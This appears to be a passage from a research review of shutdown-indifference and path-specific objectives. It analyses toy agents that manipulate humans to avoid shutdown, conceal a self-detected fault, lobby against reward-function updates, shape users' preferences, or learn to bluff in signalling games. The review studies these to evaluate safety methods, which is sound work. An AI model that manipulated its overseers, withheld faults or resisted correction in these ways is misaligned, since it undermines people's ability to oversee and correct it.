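The value of 1.5 is a reconstruction, because the formulas printed with the example do not match its description. The printed formula for the request is $H = l \wedge (d_1 \vee \varepsilon)$, where $l$ is 1 if the human would rather continue, $d_1$ is 1 if the agent manipulates and $\varepsilon$ is the coin. Under this formula, only manipulated people reliably ask for what they want. Swapping the two connectives gives $H = l \vee (d_1 \wedge \varepsilon)$, which matches the description. The printed utility, $U = s(3l-4)$, where $s$ is 1 if the agent keeps running, also makes continuing bad for a human who would rather continue. Carey's thesis repeats both formulas. If unwanted continuation has a utility of −4,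 wanted continuation must have a utility of 1.5 for the average to be −1/4. The example does not depend on that exact number, since manipulation leaves the human worse off than shutdown for any value below 2.

Both agents would still manipulate if the −4 were −4 million. Carey and Everitt prove something similar for shutdown problems in general. If a policy leaves any chance that the human's vigilance will lapse, the expected outcome can be arbitrarily bad under some human values.

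### The assumption that carries the proof

Carey and Everitt do have positive results for both methods, and it is worth looking at what these assume. Their Proposition 16 gives four conditions under which utility indifference produces an agent that is cautious, leaves the human vigilant and obeys the requests that actually occur:

1. Every policy that is optimal for the no-request case leaves the human vigilant.
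2. Whatever such a policy does at the first decision, the agent can still obey afterwards.
3. Both answers from the human remain possible whatever the agent does.
4. Shutting down is harmless on average under every policy.

Proposition 17, for causal indifference, requires much less. Some obedient policy must exist, and once the penalty $k$ is large enough, the policies that are optimal for the objective must be cautious and leave the human vigilant. No conditions are needed to deal with subagents or impossible requests.

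The condition about vigilance appears in both. Carey and Everitt call it a bridging assumption that an agent indifferent to the request will leave the human vigilant. Example 25 violates this assumption because its optimal policy is to manipulate.

The objective cannot ensure this condition, as is easiest to see in the causal version. Vigilance is a matter of how the human's request depends on their situation. The objective sets that request to a fixed value, first 1 and then 0, so whatever would have produced the request no longer affects it. Two ways of opening a conversation that earn the same reward in each of these imagined cases therefore get the same score, even if one keeps every overseer alert and the other lulls all of them. Any small advantage on an open path then decides between them, as $\gamma$ does in the example.

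The agent may also withhold information. Suppose the chatbot discovers a fault in itself that would make any sensible user switch it off, and mentioning the fault would take up a minute of conversation. Mentioning it could help only by changing the user's request, which the objective holds fixed, so the chatbot would lose a minute and gain nothing. Carey and Everitt identify this lack of incentive to inform the human properly as the remaining weakness of causal indifference.

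The bridging assumption applies Farquhar and colleagues' stability condition to an overseer's judgement. It holds if the things the agent does for other reasons happen not to dull that judgement. Whether it does depends on the people involved and the actions available to the agent. The assumption may well hold for a program that sorts invoices, but it looks much less safe for a chatbot, whose ordinary work consists of influencing the person who is supposed to supervise it. Carey and Everitt make the overseer's vigilance a constraint on the agent instead of assuming it.

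### Baselines that move

So far, this report has assumed that the agent plans only once. Real systems plan repeatedly, with a person whom earlier plans have already changed, and the result depends on where each new plan gets its baseline.

Suppose a user clicks on apolitical posts 50 per cent of the time, on mild political posts 52 per cent of the time and on extreme ones 40 per cent of the time. Each mild post the user sees raises the rate for extreme posts by 2 percentage points and changes nothing else. A recommender that takes the user's present preferences as its baseline starts with mild posts, because the user clicks on them most often. After seven mild posts, the rate for extreme posts is 54 per cent, so the recommender shows an extreme post next.

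None of the agent's plans counted the hardening of the user's preferences as a gain. Each plan took those preferences as given, but they were slightly more extreme than when the previous plan was made. The agent radicalised the user without any incentive to do so, and then began to benefit from the change.

If the baseline instead stays at the user's initial preferences, extreme posts always score 40 and the recommender never shows one. But it keeps showing mild posts, so the user's taste for extreme ones keeps growing. The plans also become less accurate with every post, because they assume the user still has the preferences they had on joining the site.

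A baseline from a default policy can behave like either of these. Suppose the default is to show only apolitical posts. If designers simulate that default from the user's first day, the simulated user never hardens, and the baseline equals the initial state. If they restart the simulation from the user's present state before each decision, the simulated user has already hardened, and the eighth post is extreme again. A default that picks at random among the three kinds of post gives a third result. It shows the simulated user a mild post about one time in three, so that user also hardens, but takes about 21 posts to reach the point the real user reaches after seven.

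The general recipe in Farquhar and colleagues' paper restarts. Their three rules for the value of the delicate state $n$ steps ahead are

$$\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t), \qquad \bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t), \qquad \bar z = z_t,$$

for a default policy $\bar\pi$, for a rule $\hat p$ about how the state tends to change, and for a frozen state. All three begin from $z_t$, the state at the moment of planning, which includes whatever the agent has already done to it. In their recommender simulation, however, the frozen version holds preferences at the starting value $W_0$. The two choices have the same name and would treat the user in the example above quite differently over time.

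One argument for restarting is that an agent that keeps planning for the original person cannot adapt to the actual one, and Farquhar and colleagues want agents that adapt. In their barging simulation, an agent that has accidentally knocked somebody into a river then takes the path that person had been blocking. Farquhar and colleagues regard this kind of response as often desirable. They also criticise an earlier method for letting its comparison world drift away from the real one, which they blame for its poor results over many steps.

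The initial baseline also works badly for people who change for their own reasons. If someone takes up sailing, a recommender that plans for the person they were last year will show them no sailing posts. A designer who wants the recommender to respond to the new hobby but ignore the hardening has to know how the user would have developed without the recommender, which nobody observes.

Holtman doubts that designers could recover a particular user's original opinions from past clicks. They would have to pool data from many users, which makes it very hard to distinguish opinions held before the recommendations from those held after. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), by Carey, Langlois and colleagues, proposes that the model that predicts clicks could either assume that posts do not affect each other or learn from data in which each user saw a single post.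 Holtman replies that the assumption is false in practice, and that the single-post method would work but would leave so little data that recommendations could become much worse, measured by either profit or user satisfaction.

### Lobbying against an attack that will not happen

In each of these cases, the wrong forecast leads the agent to neglect its effects on people. It can also give the agent a new motive to influence them, as *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) found with a simulated car factory.

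Holtman's agent has an input terminal through which people can upload a new reward function whenever they find a flaw in the old one. Each time they do, a balancing term makes up the difference in expected reward, similar to the compensation in utility indifference. Holtman proves that this agent always takes the same next action as an agent that will follow the present reward function forever. Even if it has a perfect model of the world, including the coming change, it acts as if the change will never happen. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness".

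The agent's blindness is partly useful. It keeps the people at the top in control, which is the reason for building the agent this way. Civil servants who run a subsidy scheme keep approving grants until the day the policy changes, even if everyone knows that the scheme has failed. Similarly, a project team whose instructions put cancellation out of scope will not spend its budget lobbying management to keep the project alive.

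In the basic version of the factory, each petrol car is worth 2 and each electric car 1. After the agent's sixth action, people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a reward function under which each petrol car is worth −2. At any step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby. Lobbying postpones the upload by $L$ steps, where $L$ is the agent's lobbying power. An agent without the balancing term lobbies at every level of power above zero that Holtman tried, and at the higher levels the upload never happens. The balanced agent never lobbies.

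This indifference has drawbacks. Holtman gave the agent one chance to halt production and build equipment that would raise its output from 10 petrol cars a step to 16. When the chance came just before the upload, the agent took it and then never used the equipment. In another run, the machinery for electric cars would break at step 10 unless the agent serviced it at step 3. The agent skipped the service because it had no use for that machinery under its current reward function. It switched to electric cars when the upload came, and soon could build nothing. Holtman could correct this neglect by adding a penalty to the reward function.

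Lobbying returned when Holtman let people attack the factory. If they upload the new reward function and the factory keeps making petrol cars, they conclude that the terminal is broken and attack to disable the petrol machinery. They normally do this after three steps of unwanted petrol cars, but the agent can also lobby to delay the attack.

The attack never happens, because the balanced agent switches to electric cars as soon as the upload arrives. But it plans as if its reward function will stay the same, in which case it would keep making petrol cars after the upload and people would attack. Delaying the upload would delay that attack, so for values of $L$ from 0.4 to 0.8 the agent lobbies real people to postpone the upload.

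The agent does not lobby before the upload when $L$ is 0.3 or less, or 1 or more. Holtman finds it encouraging that the problem goes away as the agent gets more powerful. But the simulated futures suggest that a strong lobbyist waits because it can delay the attack well enough after the upload. If so, the result may depend on how the toy world sets its delays, and is little evidence about powerful agents in general.

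Causal indifference can go wrong in much the same way. Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) considers people who have bombs in reserve in case the shutdown button fails to go down. A causally indifferent agent plans for two cases, one of which is a world where the button stays up whatever people do. People in that world who want the agent to stop will press the button, see it stick and use the bombs, so the agent has a reason to prepare against the bombs. Taylor thought telling people not to use them would be a brittle and unrealistic fix. Taylor's diagnosis is that the agent has "weird beliefs" about how the button relates to what people intend, because it plans mostly for events that will not occur.

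Designers could also block the path through the attack. In the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman observes of a different example that one can keep splitting off variables and blocking them one at a time, and that each step weakens the agent's ability to act rationally in the real world. Each blocked path also makes the plan wrong about people in one more way.

Holtman also proves that the balanced agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal, if the terminal is built to meet certain conditions. The proof still holds in the version of the factory example where the agent lobbies, because the agent doesn't care which reward function people upload but does care about losing its petrol machinery. Holtman considers it unclear whether anyone can ever fully suppress this leftover incentive. Holtman accepts it because the alternative, penalising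 manipulation directly, would take a sensor that reliably detects manipulation, and nobody knows how to build one.

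## When a side effect looks like deliberate manipulation

The examples so far have assumed that the agent can correctly predict what people would do if their preferences had not changed. Holtman's recommender has the correct click rate for the first panda post, 40 per cent, and blocking only makes it use this figure throughout. A real system has to learn such figures from records of people, many of whose preferences its own actions have already changed. Armstrong and Gorman argued in 2021 that this can make the method fail, because an agent that is supposed to ignore its effect on people's preferences may still choose the same actions as a manipulative one.

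### An opponent with an expensive sword

Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons to its players. An AI picks each new player's first opponent and tries to maximise what the player spends afterwards. One manipulative strategy, which they found in a US patent filing, is to match the new player with a better one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides that the weapon made the difference, and buys it.

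The match can change both the player's ranking of the weapons, R, and their knowledge of how to play, K. The designers do not want the AI to exploit R, but they have not restricted its use of K.

In the first version of the story, the shop sells a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom, which has lightning and sparkles and costs much more. The two swords are equally good, and new players know this. Armstrong and Gorman give no prices, so suppose the longsword costs $5 and the Sword of Doom $20. The AI chooses which of two equally skilled opponents the player fights, one with each sword. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, so K ends up the same. But a player who loses to the Sword of Doom comes to overrate it and buys it, while a player who loses to the longsword still rates the two swords equally and buys the longsword. An AI that maximises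 spending therefore picks the opponent with the Sword of Doom.

The designers now apply the fix that Everitt and colleagues used for the recommender. The AI must forecast spending as if the player's ranking had not changed since before the match. For the Sword of Doom opponent, it needs to know what someone with sword knowledge and the original ranking would buy. It has plenty of records of such people, because everyone who met the longsword opponent fits that description, and they spent $5. Both opponents now score $5, so the AI no longer gains by choosing the one that distorts the player's ranking. It also has no reason to avoid that opponent, and Armstrong and Gorman remark that methods of this kind often still allow bad choices.

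### The same trick with a mace

In the second version, a Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace Of Doom replaces the expensive sword. It is as useful as the longsword, but players have to handle it differently. Players start to learn how to fight with whichever weapon they lose to. Knowledge and ranking now change together, so every player who has learned about maces also overrates the mace, and no player who has learned about swords does.

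The repaired AI has to predict what a player would spend if they learned about maces but kept their original ranking. It has never observed such a player, and at least two explanations fit the data it has. Players may buy the mace because they overrate it or because they have learned to use it.

| Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Spending on record | Forecast if ranking explains purchases | Forecast if knowledge explains purchases |
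|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Original | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Mace | Original | None | $5 | $20 |

The last row gives the mace opponent's score under the repaired objective. If the AI has settled on ranking as the explanation, the score is $5 and the repair works. If it has settled on knowledge, the score is $20 and the AI still chooses the mace opponent for every new player. Resetting the ranking makes no difference in that case because the AI wasn't using the ranking to predict anything.

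The repair can fail even if the learner splits the credit between the two explanations. Suppose a simple learner forecasts spending by adding a base amount, an amount for mace knowledge and an amount for a changed ranking. It starts with all three at zero and adjusts them in small steps to reduce its errors. Knowledge and ranking always appear together in the data, so they receive identical adjustments, and each ends up with half of the extra $15. Resetting the ranking then lowers the forecast for the mace opponent by $7.50, to $12.50, which is still more than $5. The AI keeps choosing the mace as long as any of the extra $15 is credited to knowledge.

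The sword version has the same weakness. If the learner's inputs include which opponent the player met, that input also predicts the purchases perfectly, and the learner could attribute the $15 to the opponent. Armstrong and Gorman rule this out by assuming that the match affects spending only through knowledge and ranking.

### How much one variable reveals about another

Armstrong and Gorman's general claim is that mutual information between a blocked variable and an open one will tend to undermine the repair. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another, and for knowledge and ranking it is

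$$I(K;R) = \sum_{k,r} p(k,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(k,r)}{p(k)\,p(r)}.$$

If the AI has tried each opponent on half of the players, this is 0 bits in the sword version, where all players have the same knowledge, and 1 bit in the mace version, where a player's knowledge fully reveals their ranking.

Mutual information can be misleading, though. If the AI had matched every player with the mace opponent, K and R would never vary and their mutual information would be 0, yet the AI would be even less able to predict what a player with the original ranking would buy. A better measure is the uncertainty about the ranking that remains once the player's knowledge is known, $H(R \mid K) = H(R) - I(K;R)$. With the even split, this is 1 bit in the sword version and 0 in the mace version. With the mace opponent every time, it is 0 in both versions. When it is 0, players in the data who know the same things always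 rank the weapons the same way, so the learner cannot tell the two explanations apart.

Carey and colleagues, whose proposal Armstrong and Gorman were criticising, similarly warn in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the lack of an incentive on a variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a "proxy" for it. The same problem also arises in work on fairness. Everitt and colleagues give the invented example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. The predictor never sees an applicant's race but can still have an incentive to respond to it, because race affects which high school the applicant attended. Their solution is to remove the high school from the predictor's inputs as well. In the mace game, that would mean blocking knowledge along with ranking.

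### What more data would settle

Choosing opponents at random does not help in the mace version, since each opponent changes knowledge and ranking together. The AI needs something that changes one without the other. The company could give some randomly chosen players a practice mode with the mace, in which nobody beats them. Or it could toss a coin after each lost match to decide whether to show the player a table proving that the weapons are equal. If the table restores the original ranking, the company can see what players buy when they know about maces but don't overrate them.

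Waiting for such players to turn up by themselves is riskier. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who loses to the mace, ignores how powerful it is, and buys it because it looks good. If artists like this are the only people on record with mace knowledge and the original ranking, the AI will forecast $20 for that combination and plan for every player as if they were an artist. The designers want to know what ordinary players would have spent if their ranking had stayed the same. Armstrong and Gorman's version of the repair instead estimates spending from players who happened to keep their ranking, and these may be unusual people. The coin toss avoids this problem because it picks players regardless of taste. Everitt and colleagues' models exclude it by assuming that the unmodelled influences on each variable are independent, so no hidden taste can affect both ranking and spending.

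More data also cannot make up for a poor measurement of the ranking. Suppose players spend $20 if they overrate the mace and $5 if they don't, regardless of which weapon they know about. Nine in ten players with mace knowledge overrate it, and so do one in ten players with sword knowledge. The company measures rankings with a questionnaire that misclassifies one player in five. Even with unlimited records, the best forecast for a mace player whose answers show the original ranking is about $15.40, because most of these players do overrate the mace and were misclassified. For a sword player with the same answers, it is about $5.40. The repaired AI sets the questionnaire result to "original ranking" and still prefers the mace opponent, because it expects that opponent to bring in about $10 more.

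This matters more for people's preferences than for most things a designer might want to block. Farquhar and colleagues list observation among the difficulties of their method and say that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe. A game automatically records which weapons a player has practised with, but its designers can only guess what the player thinks of them.

Finally, the experiment might show that players from the practice mode buy the mace because they now know how to use it and would rather not start again with a sword. The forecast of $20 would then be correct. The AI would choose the mace opponent along a path that its designers left open, and the player would also come to overrate the mace. More data would not change this, since the AI has made no mistake.

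Armstrong and Gorman concede that with enough varied data and a good enough learner, the AI could estimate the missing combination, but they expect it to remain biased towards whatever was most profitable before the repair. They argue that an AI with no data on rankings would associate the manipulative action, and the knowledge that comes with it, with high spending. Adding the ranking and then resetting it may weaken that association, but there is no general reason for it to disappear. This seems right for a learner with limited data or a poor measure of R. But if knowledge has no effect of its own, and the AI measures rankings well and has data in which they vary separately from knowledge, a flexible learner should eventually find that knowledge adds nothing to its forecast. So mutual information between the two variables makes the repair harder, but doesn't by itself make it fail.

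### Everitt, Armstrong and Holtman

Everitt replied that he and Carey agreed with the main point, and that side effects on a variable are especially likely when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. He wrote that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals. The team had therefore changed the concept's name from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

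Carey and colleagues introduced the control incentive as a narrower alternative to an older concept, the intervention incentive, which covered anything the agent would benefit from controlling, even if it had no means of doing so. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. The later name, "instrumental control incentive", has lasted, but it isn't used consistently. The appendix to *MONA* quotes the path criterion under that name and then states its own theorem about "a control incentive".

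Armstrong said that Gorman liked the new name, but he answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that". With mutual information, he wrote, the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The exchange ended with Everitt accepting that there might be "interesting subtleties" here.

Whether Armstrong was right depends on why the AI prefers the mace opponent. One way to find out is to ask what the AI would do if overrating a weapon had never made anyone spend more. If players buy maces because of what they know, the AI would choose the same opponent, and the change in ranking is an ordinary side effect. But if players buy the mace only because they overrate it, and the AI wrongly attributes the purchases to their knowledge, the mace opponent would never have earned $20 and the AI would have had no reason to choose it. In that case, the AI picks that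 opponent because changing earlier players' rankings made them spend more. Calling this a side effect accurately describes the AI's objective but leaves out how the AI came to its choice, so Armstrong's complaint seems justified here.

Tests for intent would not catch it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formalises the functional test described earlier, under which an agent does not intend an outcome if it would still prefer its action even if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. The same test applies to the AI that credits knowledge. If the longsword opponent were also guaranteed to make players overrate the mace, that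 opponent would still score $5 and the AI would make the same choice, so it does not intend to change anyone's ranking. It intends to teach people about maces. It is like Bob if he thought the insurer was paying for the garage when all the money was really for the car. He would still not intend to destroy the car, but he would be paid only when it burned, so he would have good reason to light another fire.

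Holtman objected to how Armstrong and Gorman had set up the problem. He found it unclear whether they were worried that the AI maximised purchases at all or that it manipulated players' rankings, and said the first worry needed no discussion of correlation. He also thought it odd that the diagram had no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending, which implies that the choice affects spending only through ranking and knowledge. But an opponent who was sure to win and then stole the player's possessions would also raise spending, because the player would have to replace them. Holtman added the missing arrow and another that makes the link between knowledge and ranking explicit.

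In the redrawn diagram, Holtman blocked ranking and then knowledge. This deals with the mace, since the AI can no longer use what players learn as a stand-in for what they think. But with the player's knowledge and ranking both fixed at their starting values, the AI can raise the forecast only through the direct arrow, and the opponent who steals things becomes the most attractive one. The designers could split off the thefts and block them too, but Holtman warned that each step makes the AI worse at its job. He wrote that picking opponents with a random number generator would be less cumbersome in practice.

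For the same reason, Holtman preferred to say that blocking a path "suppresses" an incentive rather than "removes" it. He distinguishes direct incentives, which disappear when the designers cut the path, from indirect ones, which may survive along other paths. His wording fits the mace example better than the official wording. The instrumental control incentive over ranking is completely gone, since the new score does not include the player's changed ranking. But the pressure on the ranking remains, because it reaches the AI through sales records that the ranking helped produce.

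Armstrong and Gorman pointed to a kind of indifference that avoids the problem. In Armstrong's original scheme with the explosives, the imagined change concerns a random future event. Nothing the AI does or knows now gives any information about the outcome, so no other variable can act as a proxy for it. That works for a detonator that designers can wire to a random device. A player's opinion of a mace is not random in this way, and the AI's own choices help to determine it.

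### What later work made of the problem

Farquhar and colleagues took up the objection a year later and treated it as part of the problem of stability. They write that a delicate state which has mutual information with the utility "might be systematically influenced even without an incentive present". This quantity differs slightly from the one that concerned Armstrong and Gorman, which was the information that knowledge carries about ranking. Mutual information with the utility distinguishes the two versions of the game only if "utility" means the repaired score. Ranking and actual spending are correlated in both versions, but the repaired score is $5 for either sword opponent, while in the mace version it can be $5 for one opponent and $20 for the other.

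Treating the problem as one of stability also hides part of it. Players in the sword game are no more stable than players in the mace game, since they overrate the expensive weapon just as readily after losing to it. The games differ in what the AI can learn. Farquhar and colleagues say that their estimates of the score may sometimes be inaccurate but always remove the instrumental control incentive. That is also true in the mace game, but the AI still chooses the same opponent.

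Two later definitions can cover such side effects. The impact incentive in Carey's thesis ignores why an agent changes something. If the baseline is always to choose the longsword opponent, this incentive is present in the mace game but not in the sword game. With the sword, the repaired AI scores both opponents equally, so leaving the ranking alone is among its best policies. With the mace, an AI that credits knowledge has only one best policy, which changes every player's ranking. Both games have the same diagram, so this difference can't be read from the diagram alone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also uses a broader definition of an incentive to influence, which deliberately includes accidental side effects. The paper describes this as the more conservative choice.

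Both definitions would flag the mace AI, but they would also flag an AI that sold maces because players had genuinely learned to like them. Telling the two apart requires an experiment, like the coin toss, to find out why players buy. Carey's thesis says that, for all its examples, it "remains an open question" when a blocked variable will be robust to unintentional influence.

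## Simulations that block the path and measure what happens

Researchers can study that open question by training an agent in a small simulated world with a path blocked, then measuring the variable on that path. Farquhar and colleagues did this twice. In a task about barging past somebody, the path-specific agent left the person alone. In a simulated news recommender, users' preferences kept changing even though the agent had no incentive to change them.

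### Barging past a person

In the barging task, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it goes the long way, the ice cream melts first and the agent gets a reward of only 1. The short way would give a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, which does nothing while the person is there, or barge the person into the river. Barging gives no reward in itself, but it clears the path.

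The delicate state is the person's position. An ordinary agent barges the person off the path, takes the short way and earns a reward of 10. A path-specific agent scores each plan as if the person would stay on the path no matter what the agent did. On that assumption, barging and then trying the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected reward, in which barging carries a penalty of 11. They acknowledge that in a task this simple, designers could train the agent on the corrected reward.

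They then made the path-specific agent fallible by giving it a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at every step.

| Agent | What it does | Ordinary reward | Path-specific score | Reward with the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, random 10% of the time | Takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

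The fallible agent sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident and then deliberately takes the short way, because its baseline resets at every step to the person's current position. Once the person is in the river, the short way scores 10 and the long way scores 1. The agent is not using the person's position as a means, because its present choice has no effect on that position. If the baseline had stayed at "on the path", the agent would have taken the long way even though nobody was blocking the short one.

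A hand calculation comes close to the reported figures. If a random action is always one of the two that the agent did not choose, the agent pushes the person in on about 5 per cent of runs and averages 1.45, or 0.87 with the penalty. An agent that took the long way even after an accident would average only about 0.45 with the penalty.

All of the fallible agent's ordinary reward above 1 comes from runs in which the person ended up in the river. By the same arithmetic, an agent that acted at random 20 per cent of the time would average about 1.89. A designer who chose between the two agents by ordinary reward would therefore pick the one that acts at random more often. The path-specific score is 1 for both, so it favours neither.

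The task suits blocking because pushing the person helps the agent only by clearing the path. If the push itself earned even 0.1, the path-specific agent would expect at least 1.1 from pushing and then taking the long way, so it would push.

### Users who come to like what they see

The simulated recommender comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by acquiring users who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which training methods lead a system to acquire more predictable users.

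Their simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step it draws some users, with loyal types appearing more often, and the recommender picks an article for each. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues ran, a user of type $x$ clicks on an article of type $a$ with probability $W_{x,a}$, which stands for that type's interest in such articles. The recommendation then changes the users. In Krueger and colleagues' equations,

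$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,a}, \qquad W_{x,a} \leftarrow W_{x,a} + \alpha_2,$$

where $g_x$ is the loyalty of users of type $x$, $\alpha_1 = 0.03$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.003$. After each update, the simulation rescales the interests of type $x$ so that their squares add up to 1. Interest in the article type on show therefore always rises, whether or not the user clicked, and interest in everything else falls.

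Twenty recommenders train side by side for 2,000 steps, each with its own copy of the users. Each is a small neural network that learns from clicks one step at a time, so this learning does not reward it for making users easier to predict later. The incentive comes from a second process, population-based training, which every 10 steps replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. By then a recommender has had time to change its users, so the process favours recommenders whose users have become more predictable.

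Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders trained with and without this selection. With selection, accuracy rose faster, and users' preferences changed faster and further. But an accurate recommender might change its users more for reasons unrelated to selection, so they also plotted the change against accuracy. At the same accuracy, recommenders trained with selection had changed their users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and less when it was below. The extra change at high accuracy is evidence that selection rewarded changing the users.

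Farquhar and colleagues kept this set-up and treated preferences as delicate. They did not treat loyalty as delicate, on the ground that a company may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They then changed the score that decides which recommenders the process copies, so that it no longer used the users' changed preferences. They tried three baselines:

- The fixed baseline scores each recommender as if users still had their starting preferences.
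- The policy baseline uses the preferences that users would have developed if a recommender had shown them articles at random.
- The state baseline assumes that each user type's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

They ran each method with 100 random seeds and measured preference drift as the cosine distance between starting and current preferences. The distance is 0 if the relative strengths of the interests have not changed, and it grows as they change.

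All three path-specific versions ended with less drift than ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None of the three meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15 per cent to training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as under ordinary training, as Farquhar and colleagues intended. In Krueger and colleagues' runs, however, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user after a few hundred steps, and blocking only the path through preferences does nothing to prevent that.

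Preferences still drifted under every path-specific version. They also drifted somewhat when the recommender chose articles at random and learned nothing. Krueger and colleagues had warned in a footnote that a behaviour "may still occur incidentally" after designers have removed or hidden the incentive for it.

### Swapping the users

Krueger and colleagues had proposed their own remedy, context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different copy of the user population after every step. If a recommender makes its users easier to predict, the benefit then goes to the next recommender assigned to that copy.

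They first tested this on a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward on the next step by 1. Because they trained the agent only on its immediate reward, it should never cooperate. Any cooperation means it has learned to give up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances, as a recommender does when it shapes its users. Agents trained without population-based selection almost never cooperated, while agents trained with it often did. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although groups of 10 agents with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

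Krueger and colleagues also trained 30 agents by Q-learning without selection, again on immediate reward only, and 10 of them learned to cooperate most of the time. Such an agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its records of cooperating come from steps that followed cooperation, when the reward is 0, and many of its records of defecting come from steps that followed defection, when the reward is −0.5. Cooperating can therefore look better in the records, even though defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the same situation. As with the mace in Armstrong and Gorman's game, the agent learns from data that its own actions have shaped. The effect appeared only when the experimenters set up the agent's first move and first memory in a particular way, and context swapping eliminated it.

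In the recommender simulation, Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping did not significantly affect the rate or extent of the shift when they combined it with population-based training. They thought it unsuitable there because the copies of the user population start out identical but diverge, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for another.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested context swapping. At first, the constant change of users slowed the recommenders' learning, and preferences drifted less. But the variety also kept the networks from fitting one population too closely, which eventually made them more accurate, and preferences then drifted more. A shorter experiment would have made context swapping appear to protect users' preferences.

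### Why a more accurate recommender changes people faster

The link between accuracy and drift follows from the rule for how interests change. Suppose there are only two topics, and a user type has an interest of 0.80 in politics and 0.60 in sport. An accurate recommender always shows politics, and after 200 showings the rule gives interests of about 0.94 in politics and 0.35 in sport. A random recommender, which shows each topic half the time, leaves them at about 0.77 and 0.64. The cosine distance from the starting interests is about 0.039 for the accurate recommender and 0.001 for the random one.

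The random recommender pushes interests in both directions, so its pushes mostly cancel out, while the accurate one pushes the same way every time. The user's chance of clicking on politics also rises from 0.80 to 0.94, so the recommender becomes more successful as the user changes.

Blocking makes no difference to this user, as with the panda posts at a first-click rate of 0.51, because politics scores higher than sport even at the starting interests. Blocking can reduce drift only where a recommender's ordinary score is higher because it has changed its users. In the simulation, this happened when the ordinary score was used to choose which recommenders to copy.

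The example also suggests why the choice of baseline mattered so little. After 200 showings, the three baselines would put this user's interest in politics at 0.80, 0.77 and, if interest in the favourite topic grew at the same rate as in the simulation, 0.94. Politics is ahead of sport in all three, so they would tend to favour the same recommenders. Baselines that gave a user different favourite topics could lead to quite different results.

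The policy baseline also relied on knowledge that a company would lack, because Farquhar and colleagues could calculate it from the simulation's own equations.

These experiments show that blocking an incentive can leave substantial influence in place, at least in a world with known rules. They can't measure how large that influence is in real people, because the rule that produces it is an assumption. Krueger and colleagues say the shift occurs in their simulation "by construction" and call the model an extremely crude representation of reality. If interest rose by 0.0003 per showing instead of 0.003, the user with an interest of 0.80 in politics would reach only 0.82 after 200 showings, and if it did not rise at all, no recommender could harm this user's preferences.

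The evidence for the rule is indirect. Krueger and colleagues based it on the illusory truth effect, in which people who have seen a false news story once rate it as more accurate when they see it again. They infer that interest in similar stories presumably rises too. They may be right, but believing a headline is different from wanting more articles on the topic, and people also get bored. A model in which interest fell with repetition would produce a different pattern of drift. We also can't tell from the size of the drift whether it was bad for anyone. Farquhar and colleagues gave a corrected reward for barging but give none here, because they do not know what users' preferences ought to look like.

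Simulations with other assumptions also produce preference change without an incentive to cause it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a platform with a fixed recommendation policy, which therefore doesn't adapt to exploit changes in its users. Users' opinions still move substantially towards the content on offer. Some users respond to their own drift by clicking less, which limits the platform's direct influence, but their opinions keep moving, mainly because their neighbours in the social network are still changing. The model assumes both kinds of influence, so it too provides little evidence of how strong they are in reality. It does add influence between users, which is absent from Farquhar and colleagues' simulation because the user types there do not affect each other.

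### Two signalling games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives on agents that could deceive another player. In their war game, a signaller is strong 90 per cent of the time and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the other player sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if it is not attacked. It also gets 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

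The other player attacks only when it sees a retreat, so a weak signaller does better by bluffing. Defending earns it 2, while retreating earns it 1 and leads to an attack. Sahbane and colleagues found that an ordinary agent learned to bluff. They then removed the path from the signaller's choice to the other player's decision, leaving only the 1 point for choosing the action that suits its type. The agent learned the honest policy, and its average reward fell only from 2.9 to 2.8 because signallers are rarely weak.

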